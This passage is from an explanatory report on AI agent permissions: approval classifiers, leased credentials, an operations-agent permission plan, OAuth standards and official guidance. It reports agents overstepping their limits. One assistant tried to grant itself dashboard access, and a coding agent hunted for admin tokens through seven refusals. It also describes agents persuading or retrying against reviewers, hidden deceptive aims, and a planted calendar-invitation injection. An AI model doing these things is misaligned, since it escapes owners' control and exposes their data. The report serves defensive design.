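| Wu and colleagues, hidden harm | 62.7% of 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 harmless twins |
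| Sharma and colleagues, unneeded calls | 30.1%, weighted by harm | 1.3% to 2.5% of 316 permitted calls |

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for that kind of action could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Ji and colleagues say their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. Of the 115 unsafe actions that got through, 51 were file edits within the project, which the fixed rules allowed without sending them to the classifier. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their result may not hold for Anthropic's own version.

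Giving the approver better evidence helped more than making its judgement stricter. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and shows a model what changed before accepting the result. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. Without the report of what had changed, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. A rule-based checker that read the command's text barely helped, with 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ending in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approver. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it has to cut off the network. Nobody has tested it against a program that behaves well until it detects that it is outside the container.

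Sharma and colleagues also tested Progent, which uses an ordinary program to enforce rules written by a model. By their measure, Progent left 10.3% of the unneeded access open, about a third as much as auto mode, and agents completed as many tasks as without it. AC4A, which also enforces model-written rules, left 11.1% open but cut the share of tasks completed by 35 percentage points.

### Approvers that an agent can persuade

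An agent's explanation for its request can mislead a model that reads it. A misaligned agent could invent a reason, and even an honest agent can repeat something an attacker planted in a document.

Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls before passing the session to the classifier, leaving only the user's messages and the calls themselves. When Anthropic put the missing text back, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions. But without that text, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

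OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design, in which the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more facts to check, but also gives the agent more opportunity to influence it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

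Hiding the agent's words leaves the user's words as the main evidence of permission. When Sharma and colleagues put their instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is mostly reasonable, since users are entitled to ask for things, but anyone who can write in the user's name can get calls allowed the same way. When one agent gives work to another, its instructions arrive as if they came from a user, so Anthropic's classifier checks the handover before the second agent starts.

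Human approvers need similar protection. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to describe each request to the owner using facts the issuer itself holds, such as the task and the exact permissions requested, rather than the agent's stated reasons for needing them.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result shows little about what an approver can add, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, with an average success rate of only 0.09% when the permission checks were turned off. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's reviewer made a clearer difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026) would like to see more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

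An agent can also keep asking after a refusal. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of the overeager actions in its tests. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an agent would have a 27% chance of getting at least one approval in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a reviewer that refuses a command once will probably refuse it again, but an agent can change its wording or method each time. OpenAI interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit matters because a single approved request resets the first.

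### An assistant that tried to grant access itself

An agent may try to bypass an approver rather than persuade them, even without hostile intent. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a November 2026 Biometric Update article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. During a test, somebody mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had told it to and no attacker was involved.

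*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a 2026 study of coding agents, describes a more persistent attempt. One agent tried to use an administrator's command to clear a calendar lock. A separate program refused it seven times while the agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token in a backup file. Such attempts were fairly rare, and the program refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. It could refuse them all because it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on which credential the agent used.

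Vuppala's remedy is to prevent the assistant from approving anything. For example, when an employee asks for permission to view a dashboard, the assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. If the assistant could press the confirm button itself, a confirmation wouldn't prove that she had agreed, so for riskier requests Vuppala wants proof the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security key. The person responsible for the dashboard then approves or refuses the request. If it is approved, a separate provisioning service makes the change using the approved record, not what the assistant says.

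Emily's confirmation covers one request for one level of access to one dashboard, so the assistant has to ask her again for access to a different one. OpenAI applies a similar limit when a user overrules its reviewer. The user's approval covers only one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

Broader approvals make it easier to repeat the mistake auto mode's classifier makes, which is to treat permission for one thing as permission for something similar. They also go out of date. Emily might move to another team while her request is waiting, so the provisioning service checks that she is still eligible before granting access.

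Approving each action separately means more decisions, which can lead to approval fatigue. In OpenAI's sample, only 3 of 10,000 actions reached a person, which suggests that the number of decisions is manageable if fixed limits already cover most of the work.

### The issuer's own standing privilege

Vuppala's assistant has very little power, but the provisioning service can change anyone's access at any time. Removing agents' standing privilege therefore moves some of it to the issuer. An attacker who takes over the issuer can get all the access it can grant to any agent.

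The usual reply is that one small, carefully audited service is easier to defend than thousands of agents that read strangers' text all day, and on average this is probably right. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents with equal access, and each has a 2% chance per year of having a permanent credential stolen. The company should expect to lose 20 agents' worth of access a year. If it replaces those credentials with an issuer that has a 0.5% chance of a break-in exposing all 1,000 agents' access, the expected loss from break-ins at the issuer is 5 agents' worth. Misuse of short leases would add to that.

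But the company would lose all 1,000 at once, in roughly one year out of 200. A business that could absorb 20 small thefts every year might not survive that. Attackers have stolen many companies' keys from a similar service, the LiteLLM gateway. An outage at the issuer can also stop every agent that depends on it.

So the reply holds only if the company retires the old tokens and the agents cannot reach the issuer's own credentials or edit its logs. If the old tokens remain, the company has the new risk as well as the old one. The systems the issuer controls should also check its instructions. In Vuppala's design, the application confirms that the provisioning service is allowed to make each change, which would limit what a hijacked service could grant.

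The issuer also has to be simple enough to audit. Parkinson and colleagues think theirs could be, because it only has to track budgets, leases and what each session has read. They propose using software that tries every possible sequence of requests up to a certain length and reports any that would break the ceiling. They haven't built this yet, and their threat model excludes a compromised identity provider.

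A language model inside the issuer would make that kind of proof much harder, since nobody can list in advance every input that might change its decision. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a model advise while fixed rules enforce the ceiling regardless of what it recommends. Surapani and colleagues similarly say that the agent planning the work should not be inherently trusted to make decisions.

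Someone must also be able to change the issuer's rules. A person who can raise every agent's privilege limit holds more standing privilege than any of the agents did, and Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees don't cover misuse by the people who set those limits.

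## How the dispute changes the design of access control

Some standing privilege always remains, at least in whatever issues the credentials, so designers have to decide which parts of an agent's access should last and which should expire.

### What should last and what should expire

An agent should keep the same identity across tasks. Microsoft, which sells identity software, advises putting time limits on an agent's roles, tokens and approvals rather than creating a new identity for every task. Surapani and colleagues also favour a stable identity record with narrow, short-lived authority, though they accept that other arrangements may suit some organisations. The reason is mostly practical, because if an agent had a new identity for each task, an investigator looking at 50 strange database queries might see 50 unrelated programs instead of one misbehaving agent.

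An agent's identity record should name its owner, its purpose, the model it runs on and the tools it may use. Surapani and colleagues give each record one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. An organisation retires an old agent rather than deleting its record, so that old logs can still be traced to an owner. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend keeping a registry of this kind and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it.

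The policy, the ceiling and the agent's right to ask for access should also last, and only a person should be able to change the policy or the ceiling. The credential the agent uses to ask should work only with the issuer and, ideally, only for that agent.

Elevated grants should expire, and so should nearly all credentials, including those used to exercise permanent permissions. An agent might keep its permission to read harmless logs for years, while its access token changes every few hours.

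### A permission plan for an operations agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that watches its systems and responds when something breaks. The shop's owner could sort the agent's permissions by whether anyone can undo the actions they allow, and by how often and how quickly the agent needs them.

| Operation | Access | Can anyone undo it? | How often? | How urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and page the engineer on call | Permanent | Nothing changes, but nobody can undo a leak | Every minute | Immediate |
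| Restart the checkout service | Leased for ten minutes | Mostly, since the service recovers in 30 seconds | Twice a week | Within minutes |
| Delete data | Unavailable to the agent; a person decides each time | Often not | A few times a year | Rarely urgent |

#### Reading logs

An agent that checks the logs every minute would have to make 1,440 requests a day if it needed a new grant each time, and the issuer would approve them all. The agent also needs the logs most when other systems are failing, possibly including the issuer. Its token could last 12 hours and renew every hour, so that the agent would always have at least 11 hours of access left if the issuer went down. However, anyone who stole the token could read the logs for up to 12 hours.

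The owner can accept that drawback only if the logs are fairly harmless, so the shop should keep passwords and customers' details out of them. The shop also has to assume that strangers can get text into the logs, which means the agent is always exposed to untrusted content. During a lease, the agent can also make changes. Under Meta's Rule of Two, it should then have no access to sensitive data, so the plan does not let it read customer records at all.

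Paging should reach only people, so that the agent cannot get another agent to act for it, as Anthropic's incident agent did.

#### Restarting a service

Restarting the checkout service is useful, urgent and mostly reversible, but a needless restart interrupts customers who are trying to pay. A ten-minute lease is long enough for the agent to restart the service, see whether it recovers and try once more. With two leases a week, the agent would hold this permission for 20 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 0.2% of the time.

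The lease also lasts long enough for 20 restarts in a row, so it should allow only two restarts. After three leases in a day, the issuer should call a person.

The six agencies list "system resets" among the actions that should wait for human approval when an error would have serious consequences. Restarting one service may or may not count as a system reset. In the plan, it counts as a smaller step only because the owner has tested that this service recovers without losing orders. Restarting the main database should require human approval.

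#### Deleting data

The agencies' guidance uses an invented case to show why the agent should not be able to delete data. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

The best objection to a ban on standing privilege is that an agent may need to act in an emergency, such as when a disk fills up at 3 a.m. and the shop can't take orders. Deleting old files would fix that, but so would adding storage, which is easier to undo. The owner could give the agent temporary permission to add a limited amount. If files must be deleted, the agent can page the engineer, who reviews the exact list of files it proposes to remove. A separate service then deletes only those files, so the agent never holds a credential that can delete anything.

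#### When the three tests conflict

Some permissions are used too often for a person to check each use carefully, but are too risky to grant without limits. A customer service agent might issue 200 refunds a day, and the shop may not get the money back if one goes to a thief. The owner could let the agent refund up to $50 to the card that paid for the order and require a person to approve anything larger. Limiting the size and destination of each refund would protect the shop more than a short lease would.

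Surapani and colleagues propose similar tiers. The agent makes low-risk reads with a narrow token, the receiving service checks medium-risk actions more closely, and a person approves deletions, payments, outside messages, software releases and changes to permissions. The refund rule departs from their advice by allowing small payments without a person's approval, which may be reasonable if the shop can afford to lose a few.

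### One request from start to finish

At 3:10 a.m. the checkout service stops responding, and the agent concludes from the logs that a restart would help.

The agent proves its identity to the issuer by signing a message with its private key. It then names the task (incident 4127), the resource (the checkout service) and the action (a restart), and asks for ten minutes of access.

The policy engine checks that the agent's record is active and that the ceiling allows the restart. It also queries the monitoring system to check that incident 4127 exists and the service is down, so the decision does not rely on the agent's claims. Surapani and colleagues' checklist includes the question of whether any operation depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and they think most organisations cannot currently rule this out.

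If everything matches, the issuer creates a credential that can restart only the checkout service and expires at 3:20. The agent sends it with the restart command. The system that runs the shop's software then does its own check of the credential, including the service, action and expiry time. Microsoft warns that a tool that relies on an earlier component to have done the checking becomes the weakest link.

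#### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues use an invented example to show why one check is not enough. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send the email. A check that accounts for the task refuses both actions, because the user delegated only reading the calendar.

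The email service alone could not make that decision. It would have only a valid credential and an outside recipient to go on, so it would have to block all outside email or let this one through. A check beside the model has access to the task, but another agent might bypass it by calling the email service directly. The organisation therefore needs both checks. In the shop, the issuer compares the request with the incident, and the system that performs the restart rejects any call without the right credential.

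#### Logging the action and ending the access

The log entry should identify the agent, the access it used, the service it restarted and the time. Microsoft adds the user the agent acted for, if any, and a shared reference number that links the agent's request to what each later system did. The agent should not be able to edit this record. Few organisations seem to have such a record for all their agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment.

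A lost reply can also lead an agent to repeat a command. Suppose the restart works but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again and interrupts the service just as it recovers. Vuppala, in Biometric Update, describes a fix for access requests that would also work here. The system gives each request a number, and an identical retry returns the original result instead of starting a new action.

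The agent's access should end when the service is healthy again, even if that happens at 3:13. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent an hour's access to a database and withdraws it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, but the designer also has to decide what happens to a query already running at minute 45. The answer is fairly clear for a restart. The system should let it finish, since stopping halfway could leave the shop without a checkout, and refuse any new one.

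### What two OAuth standards add

Two published extensions to OAuth help carry this information between systems.

*OAuth Token Exchange* lets an agent act for a user without impersonating them. In Vuppala's example, an employee named Emily wants to view a dashboard. The assistant gives the issuer a token that represents Emily and proof of its own identity, and gets back a new token that records both. The application can then tell the assistant's call from Emily's own, which it couldn't do if the assistant had used her login, because the log would show only Emily.

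*Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension, lets a program ask for permission to take one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. An ordinary OAuth scope, such as "email.send", is less precise because it doesn't specify who may receive the email or why. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent finds one for $847, and it is authorized to book a flight to that city on that date for up to $1,500. A structured request could include those limits when sent to the payment service, but a scope called "payments" could not.

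The operations agent would benefit mainly from the second extension, which would let it request permission specifically to restart the checkout service. Token Exchange would add little, because the agent isn't acting on a user's behalf at 3:10 a.m.

Neither standard specifies what Emily may delegate or whether the agent should restart anything. The organisation has to write that policy, and the receiving system has to enforce it. The systems also need to use the same terms. If the issuer writes "restart" and the hosting company recognises only "manage", the precise request may become a broad one again. Surapani and colleagues add that no standard translates a request in ordinary language into these limits.

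The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, now supports part of the just-in-time process. Under its July 2026 revision, an agent can start with narrow access and ask for more when a call fails for lack of permission. This covers only the step from the agent's program to the tool server, so MCP does not carry the user's limits further if that server calls another service. NIST's *Back to the Future* points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to pass that context along a chain of calls and help ensure that authority narrows on the way.

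### Events that should reopen a configuration

Even a good plan goes out of date, so the owner should review it when the agent gets a new model or tool, when the previous owner leaves, when the agent's purpose changes, or when the agent has gone unused for a long time.

A new model may find uses for old permissions, as Anthropic's incident agent did. When the shop changes the model, it could suspend the agent's restart leases, let it keep reading logs, and replay some past incidents in a test environment before restoring the leases. This takes a few hours of human work per upgrade, which seems reasonable for an agent that can take the checkout offline.

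New tools are easier to miss because they can arrive without anyone changing the agent's code. If a tool server adds a payment function, an agent that already uses the server may be able to make payments the same day. Surapani and colleagues want a new review whenever somebody adds a tool, a tool's description changes, or the agent passes work to a sub-agent.

Another proposal is to tie an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until the issuer authorised the agent again. This would catch changes that people forget to report, but it would have to allow for routine ones. An agent's memory changes all day, and correcting a spelling mistake in its instructions should not stop it from responding to an outage. A fingerprint of only the model and the tool list would be cruder but much easier to use.

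When an agent's owner leaves, the agent's record should pass to a named person before the owner's account closes. If nobody accepts it, the issuer should stop granting the agent leases. The agent could still read logs and page an engineer, so monitoring would continue.

An agent's purpose tends to change gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only needs to look for problems. Later the team wants it to fix them, so somebody grants more access than necessary and nobody redesigns the role. The owner should compare each new permission with the agent's recorded purpose and review the whole plan if they do not match.

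A long period without use is the most ambiguous of the five. If the agent has not read a log for a month, it has probably stopped working, and the owner can suspend the agent. But if it has not restarted the checkout service for 90 days, the service may have become reliable, and the next failure could be urgent. The issuer should ask the owner before removing the restart permission, and remove it if nobody answers.

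Scheduled reviews would catch changes that trigger none of these events. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) draws on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to recommend that temporary agents expire automatically and that access for long-lived ones be justified regularly.

### Seven requirements and the gaps in meeting them

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorising agents. They then rated how well ten families of existing technology meet them.

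| Requirement | Meaning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every action leads back to a verified person through every agent involved | Organisations cannot reconstruct the chain across company boundaries |
| Explicit delegation | The grant states what the agent may do, to what, for how long and why | Systems do not share a vocabulary for tasks |
| Monotonic attenuation | No agent can pass on more authority than it received | The receiver often cannot verify this |
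| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted access | No existing technology does more than part of this |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task ends | Tokens expire by the clock |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model checks each call and can refuse it | No standard ensures that every call meets such a control |
| Tamper-resistant audit | A protected record links actions to people | Companies struggle to combine their records |

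The largest gap is in limiting combined access. For every other requirement, the researchers rated at least one family of technology as substantial or better, but they found nothing that could compare everything an agent had learned with what its task required. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling blocks some known combinations but does not measure what an agent can infer from the data it is allowed to read. The shop's plan avoids the problem crudely, by keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

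Surapani and colleagues also applied the requirements to three arrangements: an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical workflow in which one company's agent gives work to another's. None narrowed authority between agents or limited combined access, and the workflow between companies met none of the seven requirements. The researchers trace most of these failures to systems passing each other a credential without the task it is for. In Bedrock, for example, one agent calls another with its role's permissions, not with a narrower version of what the user delegated.

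These ratings are informed judgements, not test results. Two of the researchers assigned them separately and initially disagreed on nine of the 70. Much of the evidence comes from preprints and prototypes. A rating of "none" means only that the review found nothing suitable.

Not every owner needs all seven at once. For one agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, Surapani and colleagues consider attributability and runtime enforcement essential, an audit record important, and the other four less urgent. The shop's agent is in roughly this position, but it would need the rest if it started giving work to a supplier's agent.

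The work may also fall on people who gain little from it. A company that runs a tool server has to build the detailed checks, while its customers get most of the benefit. Surapani and colleagues compare this with the slow adoption of email authentication, and suggest changing the incentive through regulation or legal liability.

### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies mostly support this kind of mixed design. They want agents to have less standing privilege, but none of the guidance here bans it.

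The 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) explain that its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles, starting with least privilege, then traceable identity and auditability. They add that some of the practices are well established, while others, especially those for groups of agents, still need research. The consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", so it is not binding.

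NIST is still developing its advice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, and asked for comments. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, criticises shared logins, long-lived keys and broad access. It uses the phrase "least standing privilege", which implies that some standing privilege will remain.

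In October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try. A strict reading of "temporary" would rule out the shop's permanent access to logs. But organisations should apply the principles according to risk, and NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten. A practice guide with worked examples will follow.

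The six agencies give the most detailed advice, and they object more to one-time configuration than to standing privilege. In one invented scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies therefore want a central policy service to check every request while the agent is running.

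They ask for just-in-time credentials only for "high-impact or privileged actions". For everything else, they want the smallest permissions the task requires, which organisations may assign through roles. In their list of basic precautions, they go a little further and recommend that credentials expire when the job is complete and that elevated rights be removed immediately. An agent could meet all these recommendations and still have lasting permission to read harmless logs.

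The agencies are much stricter about which jobs agents should do at all. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and restarting the service that takes a shop's payments may not qualify. An owner who followed that advice closely would let the agent read the logs and page an engineer, but would leave the restart to a person.
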